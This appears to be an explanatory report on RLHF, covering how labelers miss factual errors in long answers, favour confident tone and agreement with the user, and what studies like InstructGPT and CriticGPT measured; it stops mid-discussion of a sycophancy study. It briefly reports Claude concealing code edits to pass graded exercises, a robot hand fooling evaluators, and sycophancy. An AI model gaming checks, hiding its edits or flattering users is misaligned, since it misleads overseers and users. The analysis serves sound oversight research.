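# Human labelers judging factual correctness: missed errors, unanswerable questions and the limits of preference-based feedback

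## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's opinions of their answers. A company pays people, known as labelers, raters, annotators or contractors, to compare a model's answers and choose the best. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of answers they chose. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the models that companies trained this way. Labelers consider clarity, tone, usefulness and factual correctness, among other things, but reading an answer is often not enough to judge whether it is correct.

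In a hypothetical but typical task, a labeler sees a question about how the locks of the Panama Canal lift a ship, with two answers of about 400 words each. Both explain that the ship enters a chamber, the gates close and the water rises. In answer A, which is better organized, electric pumps fill the chamber. In answer B, the water runs down by gravity from a lake above the locks, which is correct. The labeler has a few minutes, has never thought about canal locks and finds pumps plausible, so they pick A as the better answer and rate it 6 out of 7 for truthfulness. A wrong claim that a labeler accepts as correct, like the one about pumps, is a missed error.

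### From a choice to a trained model

RLHF comes fairly late in a model's development. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, starts from the base model, a network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of Italy, it may continue with more quiz questions, because quiz questions in its training text usually come in lists. Developers therefore begin by training it to imitate examples of good answers, often written by labelers.

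The model then writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a labeler judges which is best. This is called a preference comparison. It is used partly because people can often recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. Some projects have labelers rank a longer list, which yields more comparisons for each answer they read. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

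Next, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until the answers labelers preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, and the gap between two scores reflects the odds that a labeler would choose one answer over the other. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score would change nothing, and no particular score means "false". The reward model also isn't given the reason for a choice. In the canal task, it receives only the result that A beat B, which doesn't show how the pumps or the tidy paragraphs affected the choice.

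In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a policy trained only to raise the score tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

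People are largely absent from this step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Labelers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The policy then wrote 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts and received a score for each, with no human labels. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy, though OpenAI took most of its comparisons from models that had not yet been through this last step.

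### Correctness, approval and score

Everyday talk about "training on human feedback" tends to conflate three things: whether an answer is correct, whether a labeler approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Whether the answer is correct depends on the facts about the canal, not on anyone's opinion.

The policy is trained only on the reward model's score, so correctness influences it to the extent that labelers notice correctness and let it affect their choices, and that the reward model then learns the pattern. In a 2023 talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

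Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional pictures of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead. This looked the same as grasping on the screen, so people approved of it even though the hand had not grasped the object. They were not careless, and paying more attention to the same pictures would not have helped them.

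Measuring how often labelers make mistakes also requires a stand-in for correctness. Researchers use a gold label, a verdict they treat as true, which usually comes from careful experts or an automatic test. Gold labels can be wrong, so a measured error rate depends partly on how good the experts or the test were.

### What counts as a factual error

A claim is one checkable statement inside a longer answer. A factual error is a claim that fails the standard that applies to it, which depends on the task.

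For most questions, whether an answer is correct depends on facts about the world. The claim about pumps is false because of how the canal works, and almost nothing on the labeler's screen helps to establish that. Answer B contradicts the claim, which suggests that one of the two is wrong but not which one. To find out, the labeler has to know the subject or look it up, and the project's rules may restrict where to look. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked document for workers at Surge AI, a labeling company, who were writing prompts and answers for Claude's RLHF. The document listed sites they could use, including the Mayo Clinic and the National Institutes of Health, and more than 50 they had to avoid, including Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

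When the prompt includes a text to summarize or answer from, labelers judge the response against that text. If a news article about the canal does not give its opening date and the summary adds the correct year, 1914, the summary is still unfaithful to the article. A summary can also be faithful but false, if it repeats a mistake in the article. Checking faithfulness may be tedious, but it requires no knowledge beyond what is on the screen.

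The word "hallucination" blurs this distinction. Ouyang and colleagues measure it on tasks with a supplied text, where it means inventing details that are not in the text. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) uses it to mean stating false information as if it were true. A drop in one kind of hallucination does not necessarily mean a drop in the other.

A labeler with programming experience may spot a misspelled variable by reading code, but reading is a less reliable way to check that a program works than running it on difficult inputs. If the labeling screen can't run code, the labeler must run it elsewhere or guess.

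How much labelers can check on the spot therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Of the prompts in the dataset for InstructGPT's reward model, 12.4% were open questions, which the model had to answer from what it learned in training. Questions about a supplied text made up 2.6% and summarization 4.2%. The largest category, at 45.6%, was requests to generate text such as stories and essays, which may contain few factual claims or many.

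### InstructGPT's labelers and their instructions

InstructGPT is a useful example because its developers published so much about their labelers. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates had to agree with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. They also had to write good replies to delicate prompts. The researchers asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging, but none of the screening directly tested fact-checking. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, roughly nine in ten had a university degree and none had a doctorate.

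Labelers gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 7 and ticked yes/no boxes. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt, with ties allowed, or pressed a Skip button. The researchers also collected a yes/no mark for hallucination, but the reward model learned from the rankings. If a labeler spotted a made-up fact, it could affect the model only by lowering the answer's rank.

How strongly the training signal favored factual accuracy depended on the labelers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A truthful answer added no details that were absent from the input and made no clearly false claims about the world. When labeling the training data, however, labelers were to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first because these were what they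 cared about most.

Even the stricter evaluation rules sometimes let labelers prefer an answer with an error. Labelers were to rate the more truthful answer higher in most cases, but to prefer the other one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. A labeler who knew that the canal's locks use gravity could still choose answer A despite its error, if its explanation was far clearer. Someone reading the comparison later could not tell whether the labeler had missed the error or had noticed it and chosen A anyway.

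This ordering of helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness still appears in *Example RLHF guidelines* from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI training. Mercor also has labelers explain their rankings in writing, which would at least show whether any of them had noticed the pumps.

The instructions given to labelers can affect how the finished model behaves. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length when answering simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility (openness about the limits of one's knowledge), and the reward model had learned to favor hedging as a result. They did not test this explanation, but it fits how the method works.

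The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group, hired without the screening test, reached 77.3%. The researchers called these rates quite high and compared them with 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If every comparison had one right answer and labelers made mistakes independently, two labelers who were each right 84% of the time would agree about 73% of the time, because they would both be right in 71% of cases and both wrong in a little under 3%. But people often make the same factual mistakes. If most people wrongly assume that pumps fill canal locks, labelers will agree on the wrong answer, which raises the agreement rate. The figures also describe overall preference, and factual correctness is only one part of that. Because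 of cost, most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only a single labeler, so there was usually no second judgement to compare.

### Where people still judge, and where programs do

Automatic checks have since taken over much of the training for reasoning and coding. *What Broke & Why* contrasts preference tuning, where the judge is a person or a network that predicts people's preferences, with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the outcome. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, runs tests on its code, or confirms that an agent found the fact it was sent to find, so the score no longer depends on human approval. The score can still differ from correctness. Anthropic reports that Claude passed some automatically graded programming exercises in training by concealing edits it had made to the code.

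The method needs something a program can check. A program could compare the height of the lift at the Panama Canal with a stored answer, but a 400-word explanation of the locks contains dozens of claims and no single result to compare. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that reliable verifiers are hard to build for many realistic language tasks, and they see this as a reason for the growing reliance on RLHF.

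Even in programming, people still judge model outputs. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which freelancers with software engineering backgrounds compared code from two models and chose the one they preferred, spending about an hour on each task. One contractor understood the aim to be simpler code that is easier to maintain, which passing a test does not establish.

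In medicine, law and finance, the work has moved toward specialists who use written grading criteria, or rubrics. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) follows an emergency physician who asks a model questions from her own practice and steps in when a reply is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Experts like her grade answers against a rubric they wrote with others in their field, and Gold names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that use them. In other projects, an AI model does the grading. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) study this kind of training in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, on medical, legal and financial tasks that they call "semi-verifiable". When experts write the rubric and a model applies it, people exercise judgement only in writing the rubric, and a factual mistake in it would affect every answer graded against it.

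Plain preference comparisons are also still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks the company gives to crowd workers through outside platforms. Its short passage on these workers does not specify how many there are or how much of the training depends on their choices. Conditions on such platforms vary. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working on a contract for a leading AI laboratory says that soon after she began, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over.

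## Why labelers miss mistakes in long answers

The labeler who accepted the claim about pumps in canal locks had a few minutes to judge two 400-word answers. More time would have helped, but thoroughly checking answers that long can take hours, and even qualified people with that much time miss errors.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose answer A includes the sentence "Since 1914, electric pumps have filled the chambers with fresh water from Gatun Lake." This sentence contains at least four claims, about the date, the pumps, the fresh water and the lake, and only the one about the pumps is wrong. A labeler who looks up the lake, confirms that detail and moves on will feel they have checked the sentence.

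To check a long answer, a labeler first has to split it into claims, which is hard because many claims make no sense alone. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give an example from a model's biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. A labeler can't check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without going back to find out which film it was. Splitting can also hide an error. Two true claims may be placed together in a way that wrongly implies one caused the other, and this implication disappears when they are separated.

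Next, the labeler decides which claims to check. Hardly anyone checks them all, so people tend to pick the ones that seem doubtful. But a labeler needs some knowledge of canals to doubt the claim about the pumps, and someone with that knowledge would hardly need to look it up.

The labeler then has to search for evidence. The true claim about Hackford is on the Wikipedia page for the film, *The Devil's Advocate*, but not on Flaherty's. A labeler who stops at Flaherty's page will mark a true claim as unsupported. Searching further takes more time and may still turn up nothing, which doesn't prove the claim false.

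Labelers also have to read a source closely once they find it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) lists errors found in long research reports written by AI agents. Some reports cited a real source for something it didn't support. Others reversed cause and effect, or dropped a qualifier and turned a narrow finding into a general one. Claims like these tend to look correct to someone who skims the source, because the source contains the expected words. In the canal task, a page that mentions pumps for emptying a chamber during repairs could easily pass for confirmation.

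Finally, the labeler has to turn dozens of verdicts into a single rating or choice. If answer A has one false claim in forty and answer B has two minor ones, the labeler must decide how much each error matters.

At three minutes per claim, checking two answers of 40 claims each would take four hours. Specialist material takes far longer. Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim could take hours and that one report could contain hundreds of claims. Checking the 944 sentences in their finished dataset took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per sentence, including later rounds of rechecking. Zhao and colleagues tested an automated checker that runs several web searches for each claim, and even that needed about 28 minutes per answer.

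Labelers also lose focus. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues, annotators stayed focused on the first several claims, then got worse as the session went on. Small gaps in expertise mattered too. Someone with PhD-level knowledge of one area of language-model research was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on a neighboring area.

### How missed errors add up

Suppose each claim in an answer has a 5% chance of being false, and a labeler flags 60% of false claims and no true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are false. The labeler flags 30 of them and passes the other 970 claims, of which 20 are false. A claim the labeler passes therefore has a 950/970, or about 97.9%, chance of being true.

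An answer is free of errors only if all its claims are true. If an answer has *n* claims and the labeler flags none of them, the probability that all are true is (950/970)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows.

| Claims in the answer | Chance of at least one error before checking | Chance that the labeler flags nothing | Chance of an error when nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 86% | 10% |
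| 20 | 64% | 54% | 34% |
| 60 | 95% | 16% | 71% |

When a labeler finds no errors in a 20-claim answer, the chance that it contains one falls from 64% to 34%. But a 60-claim answer in which the labeler finds no errors probably still contains one. To bring the chance of a remaining error down to 5%, the labeler would have to notice 95% of false claims in a 20-claim answer and 98% in a 60-claim one.

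Sixty claims is a realistic number. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the biographies averaged about 60 claims after the first sentence. The other two inputs are also realistic, at least for some tasks. In 100-word biographies by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Wikipedia or web search results supported 94.5% of claims.

Huang and colleagues provide a rough estimate of the share of errors people notice. They recruited PhD students to verify reports in fields where the students had published, and each student chose the reports they felt most confident about. The reports contained 143 hidden test sentences with known verdicts, 120 of which the researchers had made false. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged 87 of the 143 sentences correctly, or 60.8%. Since only 23 of the sentences were true, the students caught between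 64 and 87 of the false ones, or 53% to 73%. Marking every hidden sentence as unsupported would have scored 84%. The researchers designed these errors to be realistic but hard, so labelers may do better on ordinary text. Google DeepMind's unassisted labelers, for instance, judged 75.1% of sentences correctly.

### When errors are not independent

The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that whether one claim is false doesn't depend on whether others are, and that labelers notice each false claim independently of the others. Both assumptions can be wrong, and their failures change the result in opposite directions.

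Errors may cluster in certain answers because the model knows some subjects much better than others. Suppose that a quarter of 20-claim answers have a 20% error rate and the rest have no errors, so the average is still 5%. An answer with errors then contains about four false claims, and a labeler who notices 60% of false claims will almost always flag at least one. Only 2% of the unflagged answers contain an error, compared with 34% when errors are spread evenly across answers.

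Misses may also cluster by labeler. Suppose errors are again spread evenly, but 60% of labelers know the subject and notice every error, while the other 40% notice none. Labelers still catch 60% of errors on average, but now 42% of unflagged 20-claim answers contain an error, as do 89% of unflagged 60-claim answers. If both kinds of clustering occur, 12% of unflagged 20-claim answers contain an error, and most of those contain several.

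In all these cases, labelers miss an average of 0.4 errors per 20-claim answer. Clustering changes how the missed errors are distributed across answers, which matters because another person doing spot checks will catch a few badly wrong answers more easily than single errors scattered over many.

Zhao and colleagues found that in model-written biographies, a false claim made the next one slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, and that the effect vanished beyond the next claim. This supports treating neighboring claims as roughly independent. However, they compared each claim with the average for its own biography, so the result doesn't rule out large differences between biographies. It also concerns the model's errors, so it doesn't show whether a labeler who misses one error is likely to miss the next. That seems likely when both errors require the same background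 knowledge.

### Longer answers are also less accurate per claim

Longer answers give labelers more claims to check, and those claims are also less reliable. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has almost nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one.

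The exact levels are uncertain because they come from an automated checker, which matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 89.3% of a sample of claims. Its error rate is therefore at least as large as the one it was measuring. The downward trend is easier to trust, as long as the checker doesn't become stricter with longer answers.

In the original biographies, the first sentence was 97.1% accurate, while the sentences after it were 90.8% accurate. This drop is better explained by the model starting with the facts it is most reliable on, and then having to use shakier details, than by early mistakes leading to later ones. When the researchers made the first sentence of each biography less accurate and let the model continue, the sentences that followed were still 91.2% accurate. The part of a long answer that most needs checking therefore seems to come after the opening,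 when a tired labeler may already be skimming.

### What OpenAI's code reviewers missed

The most detailed public measurement of labelers at a leading AI company comes from a study of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of other models' answers. The researchers tested it against contractors from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data.

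These people had much better conditions than the labeler in the canal task. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task. They declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because the task was broken or not in English.

Other contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, so that the bugs would be real and known in advance. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. A new reviewer then critiqued the altered code without knowing what the bug was. Contractors read the bug's description and rated whether each critique had caught it, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the critique.

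Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues show the shares as bars without printed values, but in a separate chart the models caught very roughly 70 to 80%. Contractors also preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on this code.

In the paper's example of this kind of error, a user asks for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". A reviewer who runs the code on obvious test cases sees it succeed, and has to think like an attacker to notice that it would also allow a file in a folder called "/safedir2".

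McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and gave three reasons for the gap. The most important was that people made fewer comments when they worked without AI help. They also sometimes lacked specific knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, despite their general experience, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The low number of comments is notable because these reviewers had taken 50 minutes, but a reviewer who has found one or two problems has no obvious way to tell that another remains.

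The comparison exaggerates how much reviewers miss in normal work, because the inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find than typical ones. The researchers also had a test set of natural bugs, but a labeler had already caught these, so they were easier to find than average. Neither set measures how often labelers miss a model's ordinary mistakes. The researchers also thought that some people could surely beat the models, but argued that the contractors were representative of those who produced the actual training data.

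### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

In another test, closer to ordinary work, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT look for problems in ChatGPT training data that a first labeler had rated as flawless. Most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second labeler rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

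The 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so it isn't the share of all answers rated flawless that had serious errors. Some of the downgrades may have been mistakes, since CriticGPT sometimes reports bugs that don't exist and people sometimes believe it. Still, the result suggests that a second reader often misses the same errors as the first, and that people could see many of them once they were pointed out.

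Contractors also wrote better critiques when they started from CriticGPT's draft. On natural bugs, other contractors preferred the assisted critiques to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time. The assisted critiques were more thorough than critiques people wrote alone and contained fewer invented problems than the model's own. People often deleted comments from the draft but less often added new ones.

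In a separate experiment, critiques from an early model made no significant difference to how accurately contractors judged code. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and they couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell steadily as the problems got harder. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) notes that the study used fairly short answers and errors that a reviewer could point to in one place. The study did not solve the problem of mistakes spread across many parts of an answer. The researchers also didn't train a model on the improved labels to see if it wrote better code, because this was too expensive.

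These measurements are all from 2024. AI models have become far better at finding bugs since then, so the models' results are out of date. The results for human reviewers probably still hold, except that reviewers now face longer programs with subtler errors.

### Experts reading prose

Researchers can't run tests on prose as they can on code, so they usually ask experts to mark its errors. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) did this in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, using 698 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question came with the top-voted human answer and one by GPT-4. The experts, three in each of seven fields, had or were studying for a degree in the subject. They highlighted each faulty passage, explained what was wrong with it and chose the better answer. The resulting dataset, HaluQuestQA, has about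 1,800 marked passages.

One answer about nuclear weapons called uranium "a fairly rare element". An expert marked this as false, citing the World Nuclear Association. A labeler could easily miss the mistake because the rest of the passage correctly says that a bomb needs a rare isotope of uranium.

The experts found few factual errors in either set of answers. They complained more about missing information and unhelpful references, including web links that GPT-4 had made up. But the factuality score is the share of sentences that the experts did not mark as false. An answer can score high because it has few errors or because the expert missed them, and without planted errors the study could not distinguish the two. Huang and colleagues' specialists missed many planted errors, so the high scores are weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

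The experts also agreed only weakly on which answer was better, even after marking errors. Across all fields, they preferred GPT-4's answer 80.7% of the time, but on a sample that several of them judged, their agreement averaged 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.59 in law and 0.01 in physics. The sample was only about 15% of the data, so the figures for single fields are rough. Like InstructGPT's agreement rates, they measure agreement on overall preference.

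### Wrong answers in an expert exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions for testing AI models. Its reference answers are short, but to check one, a reviewer has to follow the reasoning behind it, which takes the same work as checking a long answer. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, with a prize pool of $500,000. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each of about 13,000 submissions one to three reviews, and organizers and trained reviewers then picked the best.

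However, the reviewers were told to spend no more than five minutes checking the reasoning behind each answer (Ríos, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the process did not require a full accuracy check.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images, using its own literature-search agent and outside experts. Ríos reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. Only a few atoms of oganesson have ever existed, all made in laboratories, and chemists predict that it would be a solid. The exam's organizers then reviewed a subset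 of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed on about 18% of them.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire exam, approving 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Many revisions fixed only the explanation or formatting, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers. When the reference answer was at fault, it was usually incorrect rather than vague or incomplete. On questions where the team corrected the problem or the answer, AI models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. This suggests that correct answers had often been marked wrong under the old answer key, although the auditors used AI models to help find the errors, which would favor answers that models tend to give.

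The exam's design made the reviewers' job unusually hard. Organizers accepted only questions that leading models got "wrong", and a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is mistaken. The models made over 70,000 attempts, which left 13,000 questions for review. If each attempt was a separate question and 5% of them (3,500) had wrong keys that all got through this filter, wrong keys would make up 27% of the questions reviewed. The exam's error rates therefore don't apply to expert-written data in general, but they do show that even reviewers with graduate degrees missed many mistakes when they spent a few minutes on each question.

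### When a majority vote helps

One remedy is to ask several labelers and go with the majority. This works well if each labeler is right more often than not and they make mistakes independently. If each is right about a claim 75% of the time, the majority vote of three labelers is right 84% of the time, and that of five is right 90% of the time.

If most labelers get a particular claim wrong, a majority vote will be wrong more often than a single labeler. Suppose only 40% of labelers would notice the error about the pumps. With three labelers, the majority would notice it 35% of the time, and with eleven, only 25%. Labelers can be 75% accurate overall and still get many claims like this one wrong, because they do well on the easy claims.

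A project could instead flag a claim whenever any labeler objects. With three independent labelers who each notice 60% of errors, this rule catches 94% of them. But if each labeler also wrongly flags 5% of true claims, the group flags 14% of true claims, and someone has to separate these from the real errors. In the organizers' review of Humanity's Last Exam, the disagreement rate rose from 18% to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

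No rule for counting votes can catch an error that every labeler misses. Suppose each labeler is right 75% of the time, but they all share the same false belief on 15% of claims. A majority vote of three labelers is then right 82% of the time, compared with 84% if their errors were independent, and adding more labelers cannot raise it above 85%.

At OpenAI, a second labeler working alone rarely objected to the "flawless" answers, which suggests that labelers often miss the same mistakes. Labelers who can see each other's verdicts may be even less independent. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, annotators slightly outside their own field often deferred to the first annotator or settled on the same superficial judgement, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

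## When confident style stands in for accuracy

In the canal task, a labeler can see within seconds that answer A is well organized and sounds confident. Checking the claim about pumps takes much longer. Labelers short of time therefore tend to treat features that are quick to see, such as layout, tone, length and references, as signs of accuracy.

Labelers may not think to check a mistake that sounds plausible. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) had people answer hard questions with an AI model's help. When the model gave no explanation or sources, they agreed with it 78.2% of the time when it was wrong and 67.2% of the time when it was right. They also spent slightly less time on the questions it got wrong. The researchers had picked questions that most people answered incorrectly in a pilot, so the result doesn't show that people generally trust wrong answers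 more than right ones.

### Why the mistakes lean one way

Suppose a labeler judges 100 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer. The more confident answer is right in half of the pairs. The labeler can tell which answer is right in 30 pairs and guesses in the other 70. If they guess by tossing a coin, they make 35 mistakes, about half of which favor the confident answer. If they pick the confident answer in 80% of their guesses, they still make 35 mistakes, but 28 of them favor the confident answer.

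The labeler gives the right label 65% of the time whether they guess by coin toss or by confidence, so checking their accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two methods. Errors from coin tosses are random and tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but errors from guessing by confidence are systematic, and a reward model can learn from them that people prefer confident answers.

Real labeling errors can be biased in this way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets were systematic and biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. However, judging harm is different from judging facts, and the evidence on facts comes from other experiments.

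### Which errors lower a score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well an overall rating reflects specific errors. They collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Most came from four language models, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained any of ten types of error:

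- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- claims or offers that a chatbot shouldn't make
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresentation of the prompt
- self-contradiction

Using separate groups mattered because looking for errors changes how people rate. When the people who marked errors also gave an overall rating, their ratings followed the errors more closely than the first group's did.

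The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each of the ten types of error lowered the first group's ratings. Six had an effect. Refusals lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered them much less. The four types with no measured effect were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that people would ignore, for example, harmful content.

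The low weight on factual errors may mean that raters missed the errors, or noticed them and did not care much. Annotators also marked factual errors less reliably than refusals. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 out of 1 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. Unreliable marks make any link with the ratings look weaker than it is. Whatever the causes, someone who saw only the overall ratings would learn much more about refusals than about factual errors.

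Another test used answers that the models had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these misplaced answers lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt, so that an accurate recipe would still count as accurate if the user had wanted a news summary. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of an answer and that this influences their verdict on each type of error. If so, that impression may still affect labelers' judgement of made-up facts when they have a separate box for them, as OpenAI's labelers did for InstructGPT.

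### Making the same models sound more or less confident

To test the effect of tone directly, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new answers to the same kinds of prompts. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and some answers had no style instruction. Since a change of tone might also affect how many mistakes the models made, the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

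| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors roughly twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about 57% of the faulty answers in the cautious group and 9% in the assertive group. These figures exclude refusals. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

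The crowdworkers' instructions told them to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error.

Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex answers.

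Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall ratings, at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because people may perceive a good answer as more assertive. The hidden instructions provide better evidence. Answers written under the assertive instruction got slightly higher ratings than those with no style instruction, and the cautious ones got the lowest. However, the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which may partly explain the low ratings.

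The exact size of the effect is uncertain. If the researchers divided their 300 answers evenly among the five conditions, each percentage comes from at most 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% would be only about two answers. The contrast between cautious and assertive answers is larger. The researchers also stood in for experts and acknowledge that their verdicts were not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023 and the labelers were general crowdworkers, so the figures may not apply to specialists judging newer models.

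### Answers that agree with the user

If a user states an opinion in the prompt, a labeler can easily see which answer agrees with it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether human judgements encourage it.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzes 15,000 pairs of answers that human labelers had compared, taken from data Anthropic collected to train helpful models. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression estimated how each feature affected the labelers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though an authoritative tone predicted choices better in some versions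 of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. GPT-4 may also have misjudged which answers were more truthful.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare denial (such as "I don't think that's right"), a detailed correction, and a persuasive paragraph supporting the misconception. For the persuasive paragraphs, they told a model to deceive people and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 drafts.

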